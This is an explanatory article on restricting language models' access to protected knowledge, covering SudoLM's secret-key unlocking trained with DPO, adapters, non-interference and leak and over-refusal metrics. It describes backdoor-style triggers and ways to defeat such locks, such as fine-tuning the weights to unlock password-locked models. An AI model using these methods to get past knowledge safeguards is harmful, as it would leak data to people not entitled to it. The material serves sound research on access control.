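# Restricting a language model's access to protected classes of knowledge

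## What a protected knowledge class is and where it can be enforced

A protected class is a set of knowledge that its owner has designated for restricted use in a language model, so that only some people, or nobody, may get it from the model. The owner is whoever has the authority to designate the class, such as the model's developer, the holder of the data or a public authority. Classes range from a few hundred listed facts to a whole science.

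Suppose a company trains a model on its payroll files, its source code and the papers for a planned merger. Previously, human resources could open the payroll files, engineers could open the code, and a few directors and lawyers could open the merger papers. Now everybody in the company uses the same model. An engineer who asks for help with an email about her pay may receive a sentence based on salary bands she has no right to see, and she may not notice. A leak like this occurs when protected knowledge reaches someone who is not authorised to have it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes almost this case. It stresses that leaks happen in ordinary use as well as under attack, and that a model can leak a document by paraphrasing it.

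The company can also restrict too much. If the engineer asks how many days of leave she has and the model refuses because the question sounds like a personnel matter, that is an over-refusal, since she is entitled to the answer.

### Why file permissions do not carry over into a model

A model's parametric knowledge is what it has absorbed into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supplied knowledge reaches the model only at the time of use, through the prompt, retrieved documents or tools. According to *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), models tend to use whatever is available from either source and have no built-in way to recognize who is allowed to have it.

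The company put its files into the weights by fine-tuning. It took a model already trained on general text and continued training it on a smaller, specialised set. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the next words of a real document, then shifts many weights slightly to make those words more probable. After thousands of documents, the effect of the payroll files is spread through the model and mixed with the effect of everything else.

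Ordinary permissions apply to discrete objects. A payroll spreadsheet, for example, has a name, a location and an access control list, which is the list of people and groups who may open it. A language model's weights contain no such object. According to *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), any part of the training data can affect any output. Engineers also can't easily isolate the relevant weights after training. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cleanly separating privileged knowledge from shared general abilities as nearly impossible without damaging the model.

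Training on restricted files improves a model's performance, which is usually measured by perplexity. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the words that came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from 50 Reddit forums, and the fine-tuned version consistently had lower perplexity than the original. GPT-2 is old and small, so the size of that gap may not carry over to current models. They also argue, in a point that probably does carry over, that supplying a few passages in the prompt works well for specific questions, while fine-tuning suits house style, terminology and large amounts of material that need to be combined.

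### Three ways to define the class

The most exact way to define a protected class is to list its items, such as four hundred specific facts or a customer's phone number. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their system on an owner's list of this kind and on a whole subject, medicine. A list makes clear which items belong to the class, but it can miss related material such as paraphrases, copies the owner overlooked, and conclusions that follow from unlisted facts. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who wants their photographs removed from a training set. It is unclear whether the company should remove only the portraits, or also family photos that include other people and pictures where the person is in the background.

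Many organisations have already defined classes by source, without language models in mind. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term security domain for a set of records that all require the same credentials. Payroll is one security domain in the example and the merger papers are another. The paper's own examples are the clearance levels of a government agency, and a clinic where doctors, technicians and administrative staff may see different parts of the data. This definition is easy to apply because nobody has to read the files, but it also means that protection doesn't depend on what they contain. A canteen menu in the payroll folder gets the same protection as the salaries. And if a director's salary appears in both payroll and the merger papers, the definition determines who may open each record but not who may know the salary.

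An owner can also describe the class by naming a topic or a kind of harm. Subject gating, which restricts a whole subject such as biology, works this way. A description covers material that nobody has listed, including text not yet written, but someone has to decide where the class ends. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Spiderman. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it can find, pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween will remain, but removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would ruin the model. They see the same problem in "dual-use" fields such as synthetic biology and chemistry, where knowledge serves both good and bad ends. A description also has to be turned into something a computer can apply, usually a set of labelled examples or keywords, and the system then enforces that set rather than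 the description itself.

### Five places where a restriction can act

The earliest place to enforce a restriction is the training data, where filtering removes protected material before the model learns from it. For a company whose staff have different access rights, Bhatt and colleagues turn this into a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every document it was fine-tuned on. A model trained on payroll, code and merger papers would then be available only to someone cleared for all of them, perhaps just the chief executive. Everyone could use a model trained only on documents open to all staff, but it would have learned nothing from those three collections.

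Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of staff and a set of documents such that every member of the group may open every document. Finding the largest such pairing is computationally hard (NP-complete), so they use a shortcut. They take each existing access list as a candidate group, collect all the documents that the whole group may open, and add anyone else who may open all of them. They then keep the pairing with the most links between people and documents. Copilot Tuning, Microsoft's product for fine-tuning models on a company's own files, includes a version of this method.

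Training a separate model for every combination of access rights would avoid the compromise, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Tiwari and colleagues put the maximum at 2 to the power of the number of security domains, which is 8 for three domains and more than a million for twenty. *DOMBA* (2024) also reports experiments in which using one model per access level made the models much less useful, because each level had so little training data.

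A restriction can also be enforced in the model's weights. Developers commonly train a model further so that it refuses certain requests. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge, also often works on the weights. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less familiar method. The method replaces large tables of weights inside the model with the product of two narrower tables, whose columns and rows come in a fixed order. For each request, the operator chooses how many of these columns and rows to use. The model works at full strength with all of them, and using fewer limits it to a subset of its computations until the operator restores the rest, which can be done for the next user. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. However, the number of columns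 doesn't correspond to a specific body of knowledge, such as a payroll file, so someone has to test which settings weaken which knowledge.

Adapters come closer to separating different kinds of knowledge within a model's weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that is trained separately and can be switched on or off without changing the base model. The company could train a separate adapter on each of its three collections. When an engineer logs in, the system would load only the code adapter, so the payroll files would not have influenced any of the weights used to produce her answer. Jayaraman and colleagues use adapters this way. Tiwari and colleagues train similar "expert" modules and aim for non-interference, the guarantee that data a user may not access has no effect on the output that user receives.

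The company can instead keep the files out of the weights and restrict which documents are retrieved. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds relevant documents when a request comes in and adds them to the prompt. Because the documents are still separate files, their existing permissions apply, and the search skips any that the user may not open. But if Alice uses an assistant to answer an email from Bob, a document that only Alice may read can shape the reply Bob receives, so Bhatt and colleagues want the check to cover everyone involved in the exchange. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PERMIT* that an access check can't control how the model uses sensitive content once it is in the prompt, and that the same passage may contain both permitted and forbidden details.

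The last place to enforce a restriction is the answer itself. A system can inspect the text before the user sees it, often with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "payroll" and "not payroll". Other tools search for patterns such as account numbers. Bhatt and colleagues object that these tools cannot determine whether an answer to a particular user derives from documents closed to that user. Liu and colleagues worry about over-refusal. If a model mixes protected and public knowledge in every draft, an outside filter may reject them all, even where public knowledge would have answered the question. Filtering also requires knowledge of what is protected. Bogen and colleagues observe that a system cannot block Spiderman unless some part of it can recognise him.

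### Absent knowledge and withheld knowledge

Knowledge is absent if the system that answers does not contain it, and withheld if the system contains it but something prevents it from coming out. Bogen and colleagues call the corresponding aims removal and suppression, and insist that achieving one does not achieve the other. Refusal training and output filters withhold knowledge. Rauba and colleagues note that the capability stays in the weights and that some prompts can still bring it out. With adapters, whether knowledge is absent depends on who is asking. For example, payroll information is absent from the model that serves the engineer but present in the one that serves human resources.

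Removing data from a training set does not guarantee that the knowledge is absent from the model. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, from Disney World for instance, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a developer might retrain a model without one person's records, but a user who supplies that person's address and age might still get a good guess at their health, drawn from the records of similar people.

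Whether the owner needs to withhold knowledge or delete it depends on the purpose of the restriction. If some staff need to keep their access, the knowledge has to remain somewhere in the system. If the law requires deletion, removing the original files may not be enough. Microsoft recommends that customers of Copilot Tuning treat each tuned model "as a copy of the trained data", because changing or deleting those files does not change the model. If someone whose data was used in training makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, Microsoft tells the customer to retrain the model. Sometimes, though, withholding information satisfies the law. In the 2019 ruling on Google that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the EU's Court of Justice required the company to suppress certain search results in the relevant countries but did not necessarily require it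 to delete the underlying data.

### Counting leaks and over-refusals

Suppose the company tests its model with 100 requests, 80 from people who are entitled to an answer and 20 from people who are not. The model answers 76 of the 80 and refuses 4, which are over-refusals. It refuses 18 of the 20 and answers 2, which are leaks.

Researchers usually report such results as precision and recall, and to do so they must first choose which outcome to call "positive". Precision is the share of the system's positives that were correct. Recall is the share of the cases that should have been positive that the system got. Liu and colleagues count a detailed answer as the positive. A classifier that flags protected content does the reverse and counts the flag. The same 100 requests then give quite different figures:

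| Counted as positive | Precision | Recall | A leak lowers | An over-refusal lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 76 of 78 (97.4%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | precision | recall |
| A refusal or flag | 18 of 22 (81.8%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | recall | precision |

The figures in the upper row look better largely because legitimate requests outnumber the others four to one. A model with no protection, which answered all 100 requests, would still score 80% precision and 100% recall in that row, despite answering the 20 it should have refused. Likewise, in the list-based test by Liu and colleagues, an unprotected model scores 90.91% precision and 100% recall because ten of every eleven requests should be answered.

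A leak rate is easier to interpret, as long as the reader knows what it is a share of. Sun and colleagues define theirs as the proportion of test cases in which the output discloses something the user isn't permitted to see. For the company's model, the rate is 2 in 100 across the whole test, but 2 in 20 among the requests it should have refused.

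## SudoLM: a secret key that unlocks chosen knowledge

SudoLM is a method for training a language model to answer certain questions only when they come with a secret string of text. The name echoes "sudo", the command that gives a Unix user an administrator's powers. Liu and colleagues presented it at the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All users share the same weights, which always contain the protected knowledge, so SudoLM withholds that knowledge rather than removing it. In *Secure Your Model*, Tang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) had already used a key to lock an entire model, which refused every instruction without the key. SudoLM locks only the knowledge that the model's developer has chosen.

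### How training ties the knowledge to the key

The developer first divides the model's knowledge into privileged knowledge, which is the protected class, and public knowledge, which is everything else. In practice, this division consists of two sets of questions. A question goes into the privileged set if answering it requires privileged knowledge.

The key is a string of ten random tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. A program draws ten random numbers, looks up the token for each, and joins the tokens together. The published example mixes English words, fragments of other languages and a few Cyrillic letters. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would allow about 10^45 possible keys, so nobody is likely to type the right one by accident or guess it.

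The key goes into the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message and usually contains the operator's instructions. When Liu and colleagues put the key in the user's message instead, a model treated it as part of the question. The user had asked why their teeth felt rough after a whitening treatment, and the reply included an attempt to translate the key.

Each training example then pairs a question with two responses, one that the model should come to prefer and one that it should come to reject:

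| Question | Key | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Present | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Privileged | Absent | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public | Not needed | Detailed answer | Refusal |

The training itself uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method devised by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues. Older preference methods first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring model and works directly on the pairs. It starts with two identical copies of a language model, keeps one fixed as a reference, and adjusts the other to reduce a number called the loss. For a privileged question with the key, the loss is:

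L_priv = −log σ( β log [f_θ(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β log [f_θ(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)] )

Here x is the question, λ is the key, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. The term f_θ(y_w | λ, x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred response, given the key and the question, where θ denotes the weights that training adjusts. The corresponding probability in the fixed copy is f_ref, so each fraction measures how much more probable training has made a response. The developer sets β, a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the fixed copy. The logarithms are natural, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

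At the start, the two copies assign the same probabilities, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. For a given β, the loss depends only on the difference between these logarithms. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the detailed answer ten times more probable and the refusal ten times less probable. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, σ(0.46) is about 0.61, and the loss falls to about 0.49.

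The loss for public questions uses the same formula without λ, and the total loss is the sum of the two parts. Liu and colleagues give no separate term for a privileged question asked without the key, though their description of the training data includes that case. It presumably uses the same formula, with λ left out and the refusal as y_w. The model needs this case to learn to refuse, because both of the terms they give favour detailed answers.

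Security researchers call a hidden trigger of this kind a backdoor. An attacker trains one into a model so that the model misbehaves when it receives the trigger. SudoLM uses the same kind of training to release knowledge to people who have the trigger.

### Two protected classes

The first experiment tests subject gating with medicine as the subject. Liu and colleagues used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, rather than a written definition, to represent medicine. They trained on 80% of the exchanges and kept 20% for testing. For the public side of the test, GPT-4 wrote 1,000 non-medical questions. The experiment used Meta's Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, which have about 7, 13 and 8 billion weights respectively.

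The lock did not measurably worsen the answers authorised users received. GPT-4 graded the models' medical answers against the doctors' own. With the key, the three models scored 84.1, 86.8 and 92.5, in the order above, compared with 82.2, 86.3 and 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material with no lock.

The second experiment protects a list of fictional authors. They come from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a dataset that Pratyush Maini and colleagues built to test unlearning. It contains 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can't have read about them in its original training, so researchers know exactly where its knowledge of them came from. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on all 4,000 questions and answers until it had memorised them. They then used SudoLM to protect a randomly chosen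 10% of the authors (20 authors and 400 questions) and left the other 3,600 questions public.

With the key, the models could still recite the protected facts. Their ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that a response reproduces in the same order, was 0.933, 0.958 and 0.976, compared with 0.947, 0.963 and 0.983 before the lock. The original models, which had not been trained on facts about the authors, scored about 0.3.

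General ability also held up. Each cell below gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of open questions that GPT-4 graded out of 10; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; and ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The last two scores are percentages.

| Version | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.33 / 45.8 / 46.9 | 7.21 / 54.9 / 49.4 | 8.13 / 65.2 / 83.1 |
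| Medicine locked, with key | 6.31 / 45.3 / 45.9 | 7.24 / 54.9 / 50.6 | 7.97 / 63.9 / 82.3 |
| Medicine locked, no key | 6.27 / 45.2 / 45.8 | 7.21 / 54.9 / 50.4 | 7.91 / 63.9 / 82.1 |
| Authors memorised, no lock | 6.19 / 42.3 / 43.1 | 6.91 / 52.4 / 48.2 | 7.52 / 62.7 / 79.5 |
| Authors locked, with key | 6.16 / 42.6 / 42.8 | 6.85 / 52.6 / 48.6 | 7.55 / 61.5 / 80.1 |
| Authors locked, no key | 6.14 / 42.6 / 42.8 | 6.83 / 52.4 / 48.6 | 7.52 / 61.3 / 79.7 |

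The key hardly affects these scores. The author models did get worse, but mostly while they memorised facts about 200 fictional people, before the lock was added. Llama3-8B, for instance, lost 2.5 points on MMLU during memorisation and a further 1.2 to 1.4 points from the lock.

### Reconstructing how often the lock failed

For the author list, Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 96.09%, 98.13% and 94.75%. These are only 3.84 to 7.22 percentage points above the 90.91% that a model with no lock scores on the same test. The paper doesn't give a leak rate, and calculating one requires an assumption about how many questions of each kind the test contained.

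Two baselines can be used to check the assumption. One model answers everything, and the other answers every public question but refuses every privileged one, even with the key. Suppose the test included the 400 privileged questions twice, once with the key and once without, and the 3,600 public questions once. Of these 4,400 queries, 4,000 should be answered. The model that answers everything then gets 4,000 of 4,400 right, or 90.91%. The model that always refuses privileged questions gets the 3,600 public questions right, plus the 400 privileged questions asked without the key. Its accuracy is also 90.91%, and its recall is 3,600 of 4,000, or 90%. All of these match the published figures. If the test had included each privileged question only once, without the key, the first model would have scored 90%, which doesn't match.

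Llama2-7B has a recall of 97.43%, so it answered about 3,897 of the 4,000 queries it should have answered and refused the other 103. Its precision is 98.26%, so those 3,897 were 98.26% of all its answers, which puts the total at about 3,966. The remaining 69 answers were to privileged questions asked without the key, about 17% of the 400 such questions.

For medicine, the baselines imply that for every public query, the test had two privileged queries with the key and two without it. The same steps give the upper half of this table. The last two columns are a reconstruction and do not appear in the paper.

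| Class and model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Keyless privileged queries answered | Legitimate queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama2-7B | 99.70% | 99.50% | 100% | about 0.75% | none |
| Medicine, Llama2-13B | 100% | 100% | 100% | none | none |
| Medicine, Llama3-8B | 99.80% | 99.67% | 100% | about 0.5% | none |
| Authors, Llama2-7B | 96.09% | 98.26% | 97.43% | about 17% (69 of 400) | 103 of 4,000 |
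| Authors, Llama2-13B | 98.13% | 99.88% | 98.07% | about 1% (5 of 400) | 77 of 4,000 |
| Authors, Llama3-8B | 94.75% | 98.88% | 95.30% | about 11% (43 of 400) | 188 of 4,000 |

The medical figures are slightly uncertain because the paper describes sets of about 1,464 forum questions and 1,000 public ones, which don't match the proportions that the baselines imply. Using the described sizes would raise the two rates to about 0.85% and 0.56%, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

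The over-refusals on the author list are harder to interpret because the published totals don't separate public questions from questions asked with the key. If all 188 of Llama3-8B's wrong refusals were to public questions, the model refused about 5% of those questions. If they were all to questions asked with the key, it refused nearly half of what authorised users asked, though the high ROUGE-L score with the key makes this unlikely.

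A more serious problem is that another result in the same paper seems to conflict with this one. To test whether someone could guess the key, Liu and colleagues tried random strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length. They report that all three models refused 100% of privileged queries in both experiments. It would be odd if a model refused every question that came with a wrong key but answered 17% of those that came with no key. Perhaps gibberish in the system prompt makes a refusal more likely than an empty prompt does, or perhaps the reconstruction has the test sizes wrong. The 17% rate depends on the reconstruction, but some failures must have occurred, because by the paper's definitions precision falls below 100% only when the model gives a detailed answer to a privileged question without the key.

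The scoring separates refusals from detailed answers but doesn't check whether the details are true. Some of the 69 detailed answers may have contained made-up facts about TOFU's fictional people, which would make the true leak rate lower. The true rate could also be higher, because the test used TOFU's own questions and the paper mentions no held-out or reworded versions of them. If the models had been trained to refuse these exact questions, someone who phrased them differently might have obtained more of the protected information.

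### Was the broad class really easier to protect?

In these results, knowledge of a whole subject leaked less than knowledge about a list of twenty people. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, so the comparison doesn't show that broad classes are easier to protect.

In the medical test, the model had to distinguish patients' messages to doctors from questions that GPT-4 had written to be unrelated to medicine. The two differed in both topic and style, and the test contained no borderline cases, such as a question about sports nutrition or a biology student's homework. In the author test, the protected and public questions were both about the lives and books of fictional writers, so the model could separate them only by learning which names were on the protected list. The medical models were also trained on more than ten times as many privileged questions, around 5,900 compared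 with 400. Medical knowledge was already in the models from their original training, while the facts about the authors had been added recently.

The medical result is also weak evidence about medical questions from outside the forum. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite the similar name, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, on questions from the same kind of doctor-patient source. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models refused 100% of the forum questions from users who weren't entitled to an answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o refused 1% and GPT-4.1-mini refused 0%. The models had learned to refuse something much narrower than medicine, although part of the drop may be due to the change of format, since the exam questions came with three worked examples and the forum questions with none.

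SudoLM's results may show the same problem. MMLU has medical sections, so a model that refused all medical questions without the key should score lower without it, but the scores with and without the key are practically identical (both 63.9 for Llama3-8B). This may be because MMLU scoring often compares the probabilities of the four answer letters and never lets the model write a refusal, in which case the scores wouldn't reflect the lock. Otherwise, the model answered medical exam questions that the lock should have blocked.

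Saha and colleagues found a way to widen the refusals. After login, a small model rewrites every question, using one set of less common words for trusted users and a different set for everyone else, so users hold no key. The large model learns to answer the first style and refuse the second. With these rewrites, GPT-4o refused all the MedQA questions from untrusted users, and GPT-4.1-mini refused 63.8%. The drawback for trusted users was small, as GPT-4o answered 94.6% of their MedQA questions rather than all of them.

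A fair comparison of narrow and broad classes would use the same data for both. Researchers could protect all the TOFU authors who share some trait, such as a home country, then protect the same number chosen at random, and compare how often the model answers questions about the protected authors without the key. SudoLM shows only that a model can learn either sort of class to some degree, and that the result varies a lot between models. Without the key, Llama2-13B answered about 1% of the questions about authors, while the newer Llama3-8B answered about 11%.

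### The weaknesses of one shared secret

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SudoLM has a single fixed key. Every authorised person uses the same string, so a developer can't shut out one of them without changing the key for everyone. The old key will keep working until further training breaks its link to the knowledge. They also warn that a leaked key gives whoever finds it full access. A service could reduce this danger by adding the key to the system prompt after a user logs in, so that users never see it. The service would still need a way to decide who qualifies, which SudoLM doesn't provide.

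A single key also allows only two levels of access. In the company from the earlier example, engineers need the code and human resources needs the payroll files, but SudoLM could only open both collections to both groups or keep both closed. Liu and colleagues suggest exploring several keys in future work.

SudoLM's deeper weakness is that it leaves the knowledge in the weights. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, group it with other methods that put the credential in the prompt. They argue that anyone who has the weights can defeat all of these methods by training the model a little further until it shows the locked behaviour, without learning the key. They cite 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a small number of demonstrations was enough to unlock models with a similar password lock. Because the attack requires access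 to the weights, it matters far more for a model that a developer publishes than for one that it runs on its own servers.

### Later tests and designs with more than one key

No independent team appears to have repeated the SudoLM experiments, but several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to handle multiple classes of knowledge. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, gives separate keys to three roles: general use, coding and mathematics. Just before the model's final layer, which turns internal numbers into words, an added program scrambles those numbers unless the right key is present. In tests on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the right key produced useful, role-appropriate output for 91% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for at most 10%. The evaluation used only about 20 examples for each measure of quality, and the added program slowed the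 models by roughly 40%. When a request has no key, the serving software returns a fixed block message without running the model, so much of the protection depends on software that anyone in control of the server could remove.

Training one model to respect several locks may also weaken the locks. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) tested a password lock on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. Like SudoLM, the lock relied on fine-tuning the model to refuse without the right string. With only mathematics locked, the model solved none of the mathematics problems. After they locked database queries as well, it solved 35% of the mathematics problems, close to the 40% it had solved with no lock. They suspect that learning each new refusal overwrote part of the previous one. Their alternative trains a separate adapter to refuse each subject and attaches the relevant ones at login, so users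 have no password to share. With this method, the model scored zero on every locked subject, even with four locked at once.

Liu and colleagues conclude that SudoLM requires an exact match, but the only wrong keys they tried were random strings, not slightly altered copies of the real key. A model that has learned to recognise ten tokens might well accept nine of them. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by checking the key outside the trained weights. If a request begins with the exact key, it goes to an adapter that reveals the knowledge. Otherwise, it goes to a defended adapter. The correct key worked in all 253 trials. Keys with the last character missing, or with an invisible character inside, failed in all 253 trials of each kind. A correct key with a space in front of it also failed every time, so an authorised user who pastes the key carelessly will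 get an over-refusal.

In the design by El Feghali and colleagues, the key is a list of swaps between parts of the model, covering about 5% of its weights, rather than text in the prompt. Without the key, the model runs in its published arrangement. An authorised user applies the swaps to get the keyed arrangement, a second model with the same weights in a different order. The developer has to prepare for this from the start, because swapping parts of a finished model destroys it. The developer first trains both arrangements on public text, then trains only the movable weights on the private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty whenever the published arrangement's predictions drift.

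To test the method on individual facts, El Feghali and colleagues used 400 invented biographies, a class about as narrow as the protected part of TOFU. The model recalled all of them exactly in the keyed arrangement and none in the public one. They then simulated an attacker who has the weights and half of the biographies. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on that half revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. With an incomplete key, recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place. The developer can also add keys in a ladder, where each key opens its own level and all those below. They demonstrated three levels, with German, Turkish and Spanish as the protected material. A ladder suits security clearances better than it suits the company's engineers and human resources staff, since neither group should have access to the other's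 files.

These results are much cleaner than SudoLM's, but they come from far smaller models. The biography test used a model with 180 million weights, about a fortieth as many as Llama2-7B, and the largest model had 650 million. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security, and they found that the private training leaves a statistical trace that partly reveals which weights the key moves. The method also requires training a model from scratch, whereas SudoLM can add its lock to an existing one.

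## Separate model parts for separate data owners

SudoLM stores protected and public knowledge in the same weights and relies on training to keep them apart. A developer can instead give each body of data its own weights and leave out the weights for data a user may not access. Tiwari and colleagues posted what appears to be the first full design of this kind in June 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024. They designed it for a single organisation, such as a company that trains a coding assistant on all its repositories although each engineer may open only some of them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to organisations that don't want to hand over their data.

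### What non-interference requires

Non-interference, the guarantee that forbidden data has no effect on a user's output, comes from computer security. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for programs that handle both secret and ordinary data.

Tiwari and colleagues adapt this to language models. They divide the training set D into m security domains, d_1 to d_m, and give each user an access policy a, which lists the domains that user may see. M_D(a, x) stands for the probabilities of all possible outputs when a user with policy a sends request x to a model trained on D. The model satisfies non-interference if the following holds for every request x and every pair of training sets D and D′:

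if d_j = d′_j for every domain j in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Under this definition, two training sets that agree on everything a user may see must give that user the same output probabilities. Suppose the company from the earlier example trains its model twice, first on the real payroll files and then on a version with every salary changed. An engineer's policy covers only the code, which is the same both times, so each possible reply to her must have the same probability under both models. The definition compares probabilities because language models usually pick words partly at random, so the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. It also covers where a reply ends, so the length of a reply can't reveal restricted data either.

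This is much stricter than a ban on reciting salaries, since even a small shift in word choice would violate it. It also works without refusals. If the engineer asks for a colleague's salary, the model answers from its public knowledge and the code, and may well invent a figure.

### Choosing and combining adapters

Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public text. For each security domain, they train a small adapter in every layer, using only that domain's data. For GPT-2, one domain's adapters have 14.1 million weights in total, compared with 117 million in the whole model. Retraining the whole model for each domain improved the results by no more than 0.1%.

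When someone has access to hundreds of domains, the system needs to pick the relevant ones. Using every adapter is slow, and on the Reddit data it also gave worse predictions than using the best few. Many large models already have a component that makes such choices, but developers normally train it on all the data. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a selector trained this way would leak information even if it chose only permitted adapters. Suppose the merger papers use the code name Falcon for a rival's payment system. A selector trained on those papers could learn that "Falcon" relates to payments. When an engineer types the name, the selector would choose the adapter for the payments code, and her suggestions would reveal a connection that isn't in any document she can access.

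Three proposed selection methods avoid this kind of training. In the first, the user names the domain they are working in. The operator has already tested every adapter on sample text from every domain and stored the perplexities in a table. The system looks up the named domain and selects the adapters with the lowest perplexity among those the user is allowed to use (three by default). Naming a forbidden domain produces an error.

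The second method is for users who don't name a domain. A model called BERT converts the beginning of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers. The operator has done the same for each domain's training data. The system compares the user's list only with those of permitted domains and chooses the domain with the closest list, giving larger domains a bonus because their adapters tend to be better trained.

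The third method saves time by grouping similar domains into clusters in advance. It finds the cluster nearest to the user's text, then compares the text only with the permitted domains in that cluster. Tiwari and colleagues recalculate each cluster's centre from its permitted domains, so forbidden domains don't affect which cluster is nearest. However, the grouping still depends on all the domains, including forbidden ones. A change to the payroll files could move two code repositories into different clusters, and an engineer's request would then use different adapters. As written, this method seems to break the strict definition, although it would probably reveal very little. The second method doesn't have this problem.

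The system then runs the chosen adapters side by side and averages their predictions for the next word. The weight of adapter j in this average is

w_j = P(text so far | j) / Σ_i P(text so far | i)

where P(text so far | j) is the probability that the model with adapter j gave to the preceding text, and the sum runs over the chosen adapters. Suppose the first of three adapters found the text twice as probable as each of the others did. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the three give a certain next word probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10%, the combined probability is 37.5%. Nothing in this calculation comes from a forbidden domain.

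Running three adapters takes three times the computation. Tiwari and colleagues also tried merging the chosen adapters into one, but this cut perplexity on Reddit by at most 29%, compared with 38% for averaging the adapters' predictions. Jayaraman and colleagues later studied merging in more detail.

### Results on Reddit and GitHub

The text experiment used GPT-2 and a year of comments from 50 Reddit communities, with about 19,000 to 500 million tokens per community. The code experiment used Meta's OPT model and 79 GitHub repositories in five programming languages. Each community or repository was its own security domain. Tiwari and colleagues drew 500 random access policies for Reddit and 790 for the code, each permitting access to between one domain and all of them.

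The "accuracy" gains they report are reductions in perplexity compared with the same model trained only on public data:

| Data | Adapters, all domains permitted | Ordinary fine-tuning on everything, no access control |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 38% | 48% |
| Code | 44–62%, depending on the language | about 75% |

These gains were for users who could see every domain, so nothing had to be withheld from them. For users permitted only one community, perplexity on Reddit fell by 11.5% on average. That average covers text from all 50 communities, so it mostly reflects how little comments from one community help with the other 49. Someone who works mainly within their own domain should see a larger reduction, since retraining on one of the five largest communities cut perplexity on that community's text by 30% to 70%. Tiwari and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model for each of 50 policies,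 and the gains from those models shrank in the same way as the number of permitted domains fell.

The adapters worked almost as well when the most relevant domain was off limits. The best reduction was 8% lower on Reddit and 4% lower on the Python repositories. The code result may look better than it should, because the set seems to contain copies of the same projects. Seven of the 79 repositories are named cdnjs, five are named material-ui, and three are named azure-sdk-for-python, each under a different account. Forbidding one of these would have left near-duplicates available.

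The extra delay, averaged over 1,000 tokens, was at most 1.9%, but only because three graphics processors ran the three adapters at the same time. With 10,000 domains, the second selection method delays the first word by about 0.16 seconds, roughly as long as the model needs to produce one word. With 100 domains, the delay is negligible.

The system also chose adapters after reading 100 tokens of the user's text in the speed test but 10,000 in the accuracy tests, which is more than most people type into an assistant. Tiwari and colleagues could identify a fair number of the Reddit communities from as few as 128 tokens, but a few took about 8,000. A short request might therefore get the wrong adapters, which would make the answer worse without leaking anything.

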